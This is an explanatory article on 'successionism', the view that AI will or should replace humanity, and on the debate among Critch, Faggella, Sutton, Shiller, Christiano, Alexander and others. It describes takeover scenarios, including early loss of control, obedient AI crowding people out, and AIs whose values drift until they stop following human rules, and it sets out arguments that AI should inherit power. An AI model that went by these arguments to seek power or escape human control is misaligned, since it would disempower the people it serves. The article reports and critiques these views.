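# Successionism: the label for welcoming human replacement by AI, and the dispute over it

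## Where the word came from and how its meaning widened

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence will or should take humanity's place, and that people ought to accept or welcome this. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works about a day a week at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, coined the word in October 2024. Critics use it far more than the people they apply it to, who usually talk about evolution, progress or worthy heirs. Critics accuse them of making excuses for the death of everyone alive. Their replies vary widely because their views do. Some expect humans to die out and do not mind, while others want humans and AIs to live side by side under the same laws.

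### Basic concepts

Almost everyone in the dispute assumes that AI will match human ability and then pass it. A system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and one that goes beyond that is called superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would dominate every human intellectual activity, and reasoned that it would be the last invention people ever needed to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in a 2014 book and gave it its current name, superintelligence. Talk of succession starts from a more pessimistic reading of Good's remark, that if people are no longer needed to invent things, they may not be needed for much else.

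Alignment is the work of making such machines safe to have around. Sean Goedecke describes it as building AIs with human beliefs and values. An AI with alien goals might kill everyone, either deliberately because people were in its way, or in passing, as a road crew paves over an anthill. The essayist who writes as L Rudolf L complains that people confuse two standards, one of which requires only that an AI does what it is told and does not go rogue. An AI that met this weaker standard could still harm people if whoever gave it orders wanted that.

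Disempowerment means that humans lose the power to shape their future, whether or not they die out. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he counts extinction, the death of every human, as one way for that to happen. Humanity could also be disempowered while people lived in comfort for thousands of years under AI rule, with essentially no say in public affairs.

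A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is one, though it has no duties to anybody. On most views a dog is one too, and a hammer is not. Nobody has settled whether an AI could be. If it could, a world of AIs without humans would still contain somebody whose life might go well or badly, so the loss of humanity would not be the loss of everything. Some technologists now accuse people who favour humans over AIs of speciesism, a charge philosophers first made against people who give animals less weight merely because of their species.

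### Talk of succession before 2024

The dispute was already most of a decade old when Critch named one side of it. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk agreed that he was. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) repeated the story from Business Insider, along with a report that effective accelerationists, a loose online movement for faster technological progress, did not care whether AI replaced humans. In the same month, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) described Page as calling AI the next step in evolution and, reportedly, dismissing efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense".

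People on Page's side of the argument were already using the noun "succession". Jacobin reports that AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Sutton called the succession inevitable. It also quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, another well-known AI researcher, as saying that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is okay.

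Critch added the "-ism", citing no source for the new word and offering it "for lack of a better term". One early reader thanked Critch specifically for the term, and L Rudolf L later credited Critch with the name.

### Critch's narrow definition

The word appeared in a post that Critch wrote mostly for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its purpose was to explain why somebody who feared human extinction would start a company that uses AI to help patients, when AI laboratories and governments seemed the obvious places to work. The explanation relied on a forecast in which successionism was one factor.

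Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15 percent. The remaining 85 percent has two components:

- **Early loss of control, 35 percent.** Humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems and dies of it. In most of these futures (28 of the 35 points) the decisive event comes before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
- **Industrial dehumanization, a further 50 percent.** Humanity keeps control at first, then gradually cedes the Earth to AI. Most of this risk (40 of the 50 points) falls between 2030 and 2040, and in those futures the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

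The two figures can be added because Critch defined the outcomes so that they cannot overlap. If an AI escapes control and then wipes people out through automated industry, that counts toward the 35 percent. Of the 65 percent of futures that get past the early danger, about 77 percent (50 of the 65 percentage points) still end in extinction. All of this is one person's judgement. Critch cited years of study and over a decade of private forecasting practice to support the expectation that AGI would probably arrive before 2030, but the post gives no model from which anyone else could recompute the 35 or the 50.

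Successionism is Critch's name for the attitude underneath the second component, defined briefly as "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". Critch then narrowed the term to people who foresee that AI will amount to one or more new species, that those species will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and who accept that extinction. Accepting only that AI will amount to new species is not enough. The definition therefore excludes people who build powerful AI in the sincere belief that it is harmless, people who would like AIs to run the government while humans carry on living, and people who expect our replacement in a million years. It includes people who accept extinction without thinking it is good, either because they don't mind it or because they care more about other things.

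That low bar explains the odd mixture of attitudes that Critch said could lead there. One is egoism or tribalism. People who expect to die someday anyway, and who care more about their own or their group's goals than about humanity, will use powerful machines to pursue those goals even if doing so harms everyone else. Critch compared them to tobacco companies. Another is shortsightedness, like that of oil executives who do nothing about global warming. A third is misanthropy, the belief that humanity is harmful enough, to the environment or to the peoples and species it has oppressed, that it deserves to go.

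Critch names the other three attitudes for the sacrifice they involve. Sacrificial transhumanism holds that humanity is worth giving up to reach a future beyond human biology. Sacrificial romanticism with AI grows out of love affairs with chatbots, which can make one's own death, or everybody's, seem beautiful if the beloved lives on. Sacrificial "AI parentism" holds that AIs are humanity's children and that children outlive their parents. Critch rejects each conclusion for much the same reason, that AI development and transhumanism do not require anyone to sacrifice humanity.

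Several of these people have no ideology. The egoist and the tribalist hold no view about machine minds or the moral worth of a successor, and would behave the same way if the profitable product were cigarettes. The shortsighted fit the definition badly, because someone who never looks past the next goal can hardly foresee extinction and accept it. Critch grouped them all together for a practical reason. Different kinds of successionist developers can build the same thing without telling each other which kind they are, and can give each other cover. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch guessed that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers were all right with human extinction. Their motives matter less than their tolerance of extinction for a forecast of where the economy is going. Motives matter much more to anyone who wants to argue with a successionist, because objections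 to a theory of value won't persuade someone who doesn't hold it.

The term's meaning began to widen almost at once. The reader who thanked Critch for it proposed adding to the list people who are coming to think, for decent reasons, that AI systems might be moral patients, and who lobby for those systems' rights or welfare. The reader said these people might not even be wrong.

### How obedient machines could crowd people out

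Critch's economic argument starts with AI that can do any job a human can do and that obeys its owner.

Critch sorts the industries such AI would take over into two groups. The machine economy makes and maintains machines, and includes mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people and is no use to machines. It includes health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and looking after the environment. Mines and factories now depend on human workers and, ultimately, human customers. With enough automation, they would need neither. Mines would supply factories, factories would build robots, and robots would dig more mines, until eventually these industries could keep themselves going without people.

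Nobody has to run the economy without providing for human needs, but competition pushes toward it. A firm that spends nothing on those needs can reinvest more in growth, so owners who can tolerate dehumanized industry gain an advantage over those who can't. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of humans to tolerate the process willingly and to become more powerful as it continues, until they die too.

Suppose a farm and a robot-run smelter both want water from the same river. The smelter can pay more, and its owner does not care what happens downstream. If enough sales like this go through, people run short of what they need to live. Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as the likely causes of death. Research into making AI obedient does nothing to prevent this, because the AI is already obeying people, some of whom do not care about the outcome.

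The proposed remedy is for humanity to coordinate worldwide to give permanent priority to industries that serve humans. Critch calls this regulatory capture, which usually means an industry bending its regulator to its own interests, but here the interests are those of the human species. Critch, who was in the health care business, favoured health care as the industry to prioritise.

One reader of the post asked why machines powerful enough to crowd humanity out would not destroy it much sooner in some other way, deliberately or by accident. Critch agreed that they might within the following decade, and expected industrial dehumanization mostly after that. The same reader asked how humans would keep control of the regulators after losing all economic, political and military power. Critch answered that they could not, so the whole task is to keep some of that power. He gave humanity perhaps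 a 15 percent chance of succeeding.

Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of the world's economic and political power. They would lack agreement about where things were heading and which policies would help. This objection does more damage to the argument because it makes successionists much less important to it. A tolerant minority of a few percent can bring about the end of humanity only if the majority fails to notice, or notices and cannot act together. Critch could reply that competition will shift power to the minority before the majority notices. That may be right, but Critch asserts it in the post without supporting it.

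### The definition loosens

Later writers kept the word but changed its definition. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who argued against successionism in 2025 from a preference for one's own kind, dropped the deadline and required a more positive attitude toward human extinction. Panickssery could understand someone who thinks the end of humanity is inevitable and takes some comfort that AIs will carry on, but objected to the view that we should be happy about extinction and choose it. Someone merely resigned to extinction is therefore a successionist under Critch's definition but not under Panickssery's.

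The people under suspicion also changed. Critch meant developers and owners who put other goals first, whereas Panickssery worried that a large fraction of the AI safety community seemed ready to let a sufficiently aligned AI replace us. Panickssery did accept one way of leaving present-day humanity behind, which was very gradual improvement in which each generation comes out of the last and endorses the next.

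In October 2025 Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, described a family of ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Including "inevitable" brings back the people Panickssery had excluded. Kulveit wants to explain why such ideas spread, and so includes whatever might help them spread. Some of the material is unsurprising, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". Kulveit also quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that people are the masters of technology and always will be. These quotations fit less well, because neither welcomes the end of humanity, and Andreessen's is close to the opposite.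 Kulveit offers them as ideas from which an ideology might develop, which is fair enough, but a reader who sees them under that title could easily conclude that the people quoted support successionism.

Kulveit also made consent an objection. Critch had mentioned it only to remark that industrial dehumanization would be "effectively consensual" for a small fraction of humans. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone set on succession would have to use force or trickery. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might one day decide on some kind of handover, but complains that successionists often use a motte-and-bailey argument, defending a modest claim when challenged and relying on a bolder one the rest of the time. The modest claim is that some succession might someday be desirable, and the bolder one is that whatever succession we are likely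 to get, if nobody prevents it, will be good.

Sigal Samuel, a writer at Vox, took the word to a general audience in May 2026. Vox introduced a podcast episode with Samuel by describing a growing movement that sees AI as humanity's "rightful successor". The word "rightful" was new, and it implies that AI has a right to take humanity's place, which neither the egoist nor the oil executive on Critch's list supposed. Samuel's column was blunter, describing people who would accept humanity "getting obliterated" so long as its replacement was worth more. It also applied the label retroactively to a trend starting with Page's remark to Musk in 2015. Samuel did grant the successionists that human beings will not look the same in a thousand or a million years. This usage lacks Critch's deadline, which is a loss because without some time limit ordinary evolution starts to look like succession.

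L Rudolf L drew the most careful distinction in mid-2026, on the blog No Set Gauge. L Rudolf L is Rudolf Laine. TIME's *Rudolf Laine* page lists Laine as co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that L Rudolf L had announced as joint work. Laine opens by asking whether humanity should continue to exist, and credits Critch with naming the idea that it should not. This changes Critch's meaning, because Critch's successionist need not think that anything should happen. Laine then distinguishes two views.

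Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Laine finds its mildest form entirely reasonable, since present institutions are bureaucracies of humans and provably incorruptible AIs might allow better ones. The troubling form holds that humans should make no choices or judgements at all, even about their own lives, and that AIs should make them of their own volition.

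Experiential successionism is about which beings exist to have experiences. It holds that a universe with AIs but no humans or other organic life would have moral worth, and could be better than our universe or a more human future.

Neither view includes the central element of Critch's definition. Under control successionism, everyone may live to old age. Experiential successionism is a judgement about how good a world without people would be, not a forecast or a plan. A person could hold it and still fight any attempt to bring such a world about. By September 2026, L Rudolf L was summing up the ideology in more prescriptive terms, as the view that AI should replace humans, either entirely or at least as decision-makers.

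One reader of Laine's essay described a case that the definitions treat differently. Some decades from now, people who have come to know particular AIs as compassionate, intelligent persons decide to leave the world to them instead of having children. Nobody uses force and nobody dies early, but humanity would end if everybody made this choice. The reader called this a version of successionism and thought it wrong to rule it out in advance. Critch's definition would cover it only if humanity ended within our lifetimes. Kulveit's objection about force and trickery would not apply, provided that the AIs had not talked people into it.

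| Version | Do humans die out? | By when? | Attitude | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | Yes | Within our lifetimes | Foresees it and accepts it | Not in the definition |
| Panickssery, 2025 | Yes | No limit | Is happy with it and chooses it | Exempts gradual change that each generation endorses |
| Kulveit, 2025 | AI replaces humanity | No limit | Calls it desirable, heroic or inevitable | Raised as an objection |
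| Samuel, 2026 | Yes | No limit | Thinks a more valuable successor makes it okay | Not in the definition |
| Laine, control | Not necessarily | No limit | Thinks AI should steer | Not in the definition |
| Laine, experiential | Yes, in the world imagined | No limit | Thinks that world could be better than ours | Not in the definition |

### Rival labels

Other critics have used other names. In a Wall Street Journal essay described in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, David A. Price writes of "cheerful apocalyptics". He was used to two camps in AI, the optimists who thought alignment would be no problem and the doomers who wanted a time-out, and he needed a word for people who belonged to neither. The term captures a mood well, but it does not fit Critch's oil executive, who is not thinking about the apocalypse and so is not cheerful about it. Truthdig instead describes two teams, human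 and posthuman, which leaves out anyone who wants both kinds of being to flourish.

The philosopher Émile Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism", which clearly refers to human extinction. But it does not imply a successor, so it would equally describe someone who wanted humanity gone and nothing in its place. It also does not fit control successionism, in which people may go on living.

Some of the competing terms are not specific to AI laboratories. Commonweal reports the critic Adam Kirsch's worry that two currents, ecological antihumanism and technological transhumanism, could draw well-meaning people into rejecting the human altogether. Critch's list includes both, as the misanthrope angry about the environment and the transhumanist ready for a sacrifice. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, Bakewell calls posthumanism and transhumanism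 opposites, since one does away with human consciousness and the other spreads it through everything. But she thinks both treat present-day humanity as something to leave behind. "Successionism" is narrower than either term in one useful respect, because it requires a successor to humanity.

Daniel Faggella, a proponent who in Laine's judgement has perhaps spent the most time putting the view into words, uses the term "worthy successor". "Worthy" sets a condition that an AI could fail to meet.

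## People who would accept an AI successor on conditions

Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. An AI could meet only one of these conditions if it outthought every government on Earth but felt nothing, or if it had a rich inner life but couldn't keep itself running. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has devoted at least thirty interviews to the kinds of posthuman mind that would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

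### The flame and the torch

Faggella looks for two traits in an AI successor, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biologist's word for the way a living thing makes and maintains itself, which he extends to include continuing to evolve and discover new kinds of experience. He does not welcome every machine that might displace us. Part of his conversation with Wright in *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026) covers succession scenarios that people should avoid.

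Faggella thinks a successor should expand "potentia", a Latin word for power that he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. He uses it to mean all the capacities that living things use to act and stay alive, including a snail's shell, eyesight, language and love. These capacities have grown enormously since life began, mostly in creatures very different from the first cells, and he sees no reason for the growth to stop at what a human brain can support.

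Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Faggella, at a New York symposium in 2025, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. He described the flame as perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences of bliss and forms of moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying all our moral hopes forever to 23 chromosomes.

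Faggella thinks it is a fantasy that people, or something much like them, will stay in charge forever, an outcome he calls an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He argues that all species change into something else or die out, and that once machines think better than people do, human rule would last only as long as the machines allowed it. Since we will get a successor anyway, in his view, we should be asking which one to have. This argument is persuasive about the next million years but much less so about the next fifty, when people might still decide not to build such machines, or to build them slowly.

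Two people can want the same posthuman future while one favours a race to reach it and the other favours strict controls. The London Futurists podcast describes a three-by-three grid that Faggella drew up to make this point, with the future people want along one side and their methods for reaching it along the other. Faggella also talks of a coming "political singularity", when the public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions.

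### The next stage of the universe

Sutton asks less of a successor than Faggella does, because he thinks succession will happen whether or not anyone approves of the candidate. In a podcast conversation between Dwarkesh Patel and Sutton, Sutton gave the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
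2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument. Many people who dread the outcome can accept them too, since Sutton said that the conclusion is compatible with both good and bad futures.

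Sutton called the steps "sure to happen", but he was less certain in *Creating Human-level AI*, a talk from before computers could beat the best human Go players. He estimated a 25 percent chance of reaching human-level AI by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040, and about a 90 percent chance of ever reaching it. He thought the main way humanity could fail to reach it was by destroying itself first.

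Sutton welcomes succession to AI because he sees it as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, like those from dust to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child while knowing almost nothing about intelligence. Designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could improve them deliberately, and those minds could then design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this transition. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) was still urging people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

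Sutton's own advice on how to build AI weakens the contrast between copying and designing. In the older talk he recommended that researchers design only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest, because that approach has repeatedly outperformed others. Developers now build AI in roughly that way. They understand their learning methods far better than the resulting minds, if "minds" is the right word, so their position is somewhat like that of the parents.

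Sutton compares AIs to children. He told Patel that we can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified, and that this feels to him like a choice. Patel replied that kinship settles very little, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power.

Patel then offered a version of the comparison that gives the parents more responsibility. He said sensible parents try to raise their children to use power decently if they end up with it, without planning for their son to be president and their daughter to run Intel. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that people educate their children without them, and suggested honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests as reasonable targets for AI.

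Sutton is open to change partly because he thinks the current world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s who was sick of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. Sutton eventually added his own condition, that change should be voluntary.

That condition is hard to reconcile with the first of Sutton's four steps. If no institution can speak for humanity, none can agree to succession on its behalf. People would have to consent individually, and anyone who refused would still have to live in a world where AIs hold most of the power. Sutton partly answers this by saying that most people have never had much influence over who governs them or who controls the atom bombs. This is true, but people usually raise it as a complaint rather than a justification.

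It is unclear how far Sutton would go. He has said that AI could displace us from existence, but his older talk describes a future in which AIs compete and cooperate with people much as other people do, under social, legal and political arrangements that he says we should start building now. "Conventional humans" would matter less and would have to lose their "sense of entitlement". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes Sutton warning against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, since they might one day assert themselves as our successors anyway.

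Sutton bases the warning on an argument about slavery. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He says slavery is wrong and also backfires, so people who make superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. By this definition, an AI that wanted to help people would not be a slave. Whether the warning applies therefore depends on whether developers can make such AIs, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

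### A duty to make way

Neither Faggella nor Sutton argues that humanity is obliged to bring about its own end. The philosopher Derek Shiller does, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). The argument is short:

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. Replacing our species with something better may be one way to give them such a world.
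3. In the not-too-distant future, we will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.

Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives than ours.

The first premise sounds like common sense, and most people who want to limit climate change rely on something similar. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the word "extinction" suggests. Killing everyone alive would be an enormous sacrifice, so the premise doesn't support it. A generation that chose to have no children might satisfy the premise, although many people would not call that a small sacrifice.

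The second premise stretches the phrase "future generations" to include machines. It also raises an old puzzle, because our human descendants and the artificial creatures who might exist instead are different individuals, so replacement would not make anyone's life better than it otherwise would have been. Shiller needs the principle that we should prefer the world whose inhabitants live better, whoever they are. Many people accept this on a small scale. A couple who could avoid having a child with a painful disease by waiting three months to conceive have a good reason to wait, even though they will then have a different child. Applying the same reasoning to a whole species takes much more conviction.

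The third premise has to cover consciousness. An engineer who can choose a machine's psychological traits still needs to know that it feels something, because a machine that feels nothing may not have a life that could be called better.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Artificial creatures might live splendidly on Mars, or on a tenth of the Earth's energy, and then the case for creating them would not be a case for getting rid of us. A strict maximiser would reply that the artificial creatures could still do more good with whatever humans kept for themselves. But by the same reasoning, those creatures would have to make way for an improved model, that model for the next, and so on without end.

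### Successors as insurance

A more modest proposal is for AI to take over only after humanity has died out. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make it in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They regard human extinction as a tragedy and would prepare artificial successors as a kind of insurance in case runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic killed everyone. Alexandre Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) is a commentary on their paper.

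Erler raises the objection that the money and effort would do more good if spent on preventing extinction, but largely answers it on the proposers' behalf. Erler replies that we can't be certain of preventing every catastrophe, and that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

AI successors are less reliable as insurance when AI itself causes the catastrophe. A rogue superintelligence might interfere with them, especially if it was competing with them for computers. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that this depends on whether a network of successors was already in place and strong enough to resist. Erler points out that a network able to stop a rogue superintelligence from destroying the successors could presumably also have stopped it from destroying us, which would make the insurance unnecessary.

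They also suggest that the AI that killed us might make a tolerable heir. Erler finds this unlikely, because in the usual scenarios the machine is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal people gave it, but in a way they never intended. His example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a system that gives everyone cancer so that it can find a cure as quickly as possible.

Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that AI successors might have no subjective experience and yet be psychologically continuous with us, meaning that a chain of connected beliefs, desires and memories would link us to them. On one well-known theory, associated with Derek Parfit, this continuity is what makes you the same person you were ten years ago. If that kind of theory is right, and a machine could hold beliefs and memories without feeling anything, a person could live on as an unconscious machine. That existence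 could even be good for the person if, as some philosophers think, knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for us apart from how they feel. If all of this holds, then, as Erler says, we could paradoxically survive human extinction.

Erler doesn't find the assumptions persuasive, and he tests them by asking whether anyone would want the life they describe. He imagines an offer of many extra years, all spent in something like a sleepwalker's state. You might become brilliant at chess or the piano, or finish your novel, but you would never be aware of any of it, and nobody, including you, would ever consciously read the book. He thinks few people would accept. He asks the same question about a world populated only by systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each surpassing past achievements in its own field with nobody conscious to notice.

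The example is powerful, but it may not show that such a world would be worthless. Unconscious successors could keep a record of what people did, and they might eventually work out how to build conscious machines or help conscious life evolve again. They would then be valuable for what might come of them, as a seed bank is.

Erler is closer to Lavazza and Vilaça than this suggests. He thinks that if the successors were conscious and had inherited our better qualities, the value of their world would be much less open to question. If they were also continuous with particular people, humanity would disappear but the individuals who made it up would survive, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. The proposal therefore gives us a reason to learn how to engineer and test for consciousness in machines, though Erler notes that trying to create such systems carries its own ethical dangers.

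### Children or corporations

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described two reasons it could be good for AIs to spread through the universe and get what they want. They might want what we want, which is the result alignment researchers hope for. Or they might flourish on their own terms, and we would be glad for them even though their preferences differ from ours. Christiano called an AI a good successor if building it and "handing it the keys" would be a reasonable thing to do with the universe.

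Christiano spent most of his time on the first possibility and treated the second as a plan B. He guessed that the second might recover about 25 percent of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI. If an aligned future were worth 100 and an empty universe nothing, an unaligned AI would be worth about 25 on average. He said that further thought could move the figure down to zero or above 90 percent. The range is so wide that the figure mostly reflects his uncertainty, but even 25 percent gives a strong reason to keep working on alignment.

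Christiano also thought it was just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create as to our children. Optimists picture our automated offspring crossing the galaxy and making a strange new kind of art, but he thought we could equally picture an automated PepsiCo doing so and maximising a strange new kind of profit. He allowed that this might turn out to be valuable in itself, but said it was certainly not obvious.

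The comparison of AI to a corporation seriously weakens Sutton's comparison of AI to children. Children inherit most of their nature from their parents, so even a badly brought-up child is born with human feelings. A company has only the aims that its founders, markets and rules have given it. Developers train AI on an enormous quantity of human writing, so it somewhat resembles us, but they then adjust it to perform well on whatever tasks they set. Neither comparison fits exactly, and a developer who wanted a good successor would have to find out which one fitted a particular system better.

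### What the successor would have to be like

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says he can imagine stories that would put him on either side of the quarrel between Page and Musk. In the good story, AIs are recognisably like humans but smarter. They live alongside people for a while, then colonise the galaxy, where they have political squabbles and build monuments to great robots of the past. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships". In the bad story, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

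Alexander expects something in between, and lists the features that would decide how he felt about it. The first is consciousness, because its permanent loss might be a total loss. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If not, consciousness may come with only a few of the useful ways to process information, and a very capable AI could lack it.

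He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but they might work together more like a hive mind than a nation.

His remaining test is whether an AI successor would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would do some science, since even a paperclip maximiser needs physics to build better machines. But music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and art may come largely from people's urge to show off to one another, so an AI that developers had ruthlessly optimised for one goal might have neither.

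Sutton's conclusion left open a gentler possibility, that augmented humans would inherit the future. Alexander doubts that people will choose this by default. Surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Seriously merging with AI would require rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear whose brain it was. It probably wouldn't keep people competitive either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

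An AI that passed all these tests could still be unacceptable because of how it took over. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. They are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that even Page would fight them. He argues that this would not make Page a speciesist, any more than Native Americans were racists for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property come first, and aliens who would ignore those rights are less superior than they think. For the same reason, he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force.

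He thinks the AI he could accept won't appear by default, which is his main disagreement with the accelerationists. Making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with the fate of humanity, so anyone who wants succession to go well has a reason to want alignment research.

### When a value is turned up to the maximum

Anyone who says that an AI would be better than humanity needs some idea of what "better" means, and several of the popular ideas go wrong when taken literally. Technologists often suggest complexity, because brains, societies and nearly everything else people care about are complex. But a universe that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, one standard measure, would be noise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and no program much shorter than a random string of digits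 can produce that string.

Entropy, loosely a measure of disorder, is no better to maximize, because it peaks when matter has spread into a thin, uniform gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. The maximum of intelligence might look just as silly, and perhaps intelligence seems a safer choice only because nobody has a formula for it.

Potentia has no formula either, so it can't be refuted this way. But nobody can measure whether one AI has more of it than another, so it is not much use as a test for people deciding whether to hand over the world. Faggella's two traits are easier to picture, and he needs both. Machines that copied themselves forever would be superb at self-maintenance, but without consciousness the result would be the same as in Alexander's paperclip story.

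Defenders of the worthy successor idea answer that it was never about finding a quantity to maximise. They read Faggella as questioning the assumption that humans have to be in charge, without presupposing that AIs will take their place. They want to know what kind of process should shape the future, including how decentralised, how curious and how open to discovering its own mistakes it should be. They would like life to grow more complex in ways that respect individual people, but they don't see this as something that can simply be increased without limit.

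This is a good answer to the objection about noise and gas, but Faggella concedes a lot by giving it. A process that respects individuals and corrects its own mistakes might well leave humans with a large say for as long as there are humans. Somebody could fully support that process and never want a successor. To show that successor minds deserve to steer the future beyond humanity, Faggella still has to explain why they would steer it better, which brings back the question of what "better" means.

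Alexander's tests are less vulnerable to this problem because he asks whether the successor would have consciousness and art at all, rather than asking for as much of them as possible.

### The terms of a handover

These writers say much more about what a successor should be like than about who would have the authority to approve one. Faggella expects the question to become a matter of mass politics. Shiller writes about what "we" should do, which leaves open what happens to people who disagree. Lavazza and Vilaça mostly avoid the difficulty because their successors would take over only after there was nobody left to object, although living people would still have to agree to build them. Alexander, unusually, imagines that a sufficiently trustworthy successor might make the decision itself.

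| Author | What must be true first | Who decides | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | The AI is conscious, can keep developing and would expand potentia | The public, through politics | Not necessarily |
| Sutton | Nothing, since succession is coming anyway, though it should be voluntary | No central authority | Possibly, with less importance |
| Shiller | Artificial creatures would have much better lives, at small cost to us | "We", the present generation | No |
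| Lavazza and Vilaça | A catastrophe has already ended humanity | People who prepare the successors beforehand | No, except perhaps as continuing minds |
| Erler | As above, and the successors are conscious | As above | As above |
| Christiano | Handing the AI the keys would be reasonable on reflection | Whoever builds the AI, ideally after much more moral inquiry | Left open |
| Alexander | The AI is conscious, individual and curious, and does not use force | Possibly the successor, once people can trust it | Perhaps on Earth, or they die out peacefully |

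## People who want AI rights and coexistence

Matthew Barnett doesn't want a single handover to AI, so he avoids the question of who would approve one. He hopes AIs will gain power much as immigrants and companies do, by working, trading and owning things under the law, while people live beside them. He has written that he doesn't want an AI to forcibly replace him or anyone else, and that the death of every human would be a devastating tragedy, although not the end of everything valuable in the universe. Critics still often count his view as successionism, and Kulveit quoted him in an essay on that ideology.

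Barnett came to the subject through AI forecasting and the effective altruism community, on whose forum he has published many of his arguments. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, and wrote an essay with his co-founders arguing that this automation is inevitable. Critics have asked whether he changed his views to suit the company, which he denies. His median estimate for when AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year, is around 2045.

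### Two ways to lose power

In 2023 Barnett described the way he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. In his scenario, AIs and robots go from producing a tenth of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their labour is no longer worth much, and keep their official titles while AIs run things. The AIs are content to serve at first, but their values drift, and they eventually decide to follow different rules. He wrote at the time that this would be very bad.

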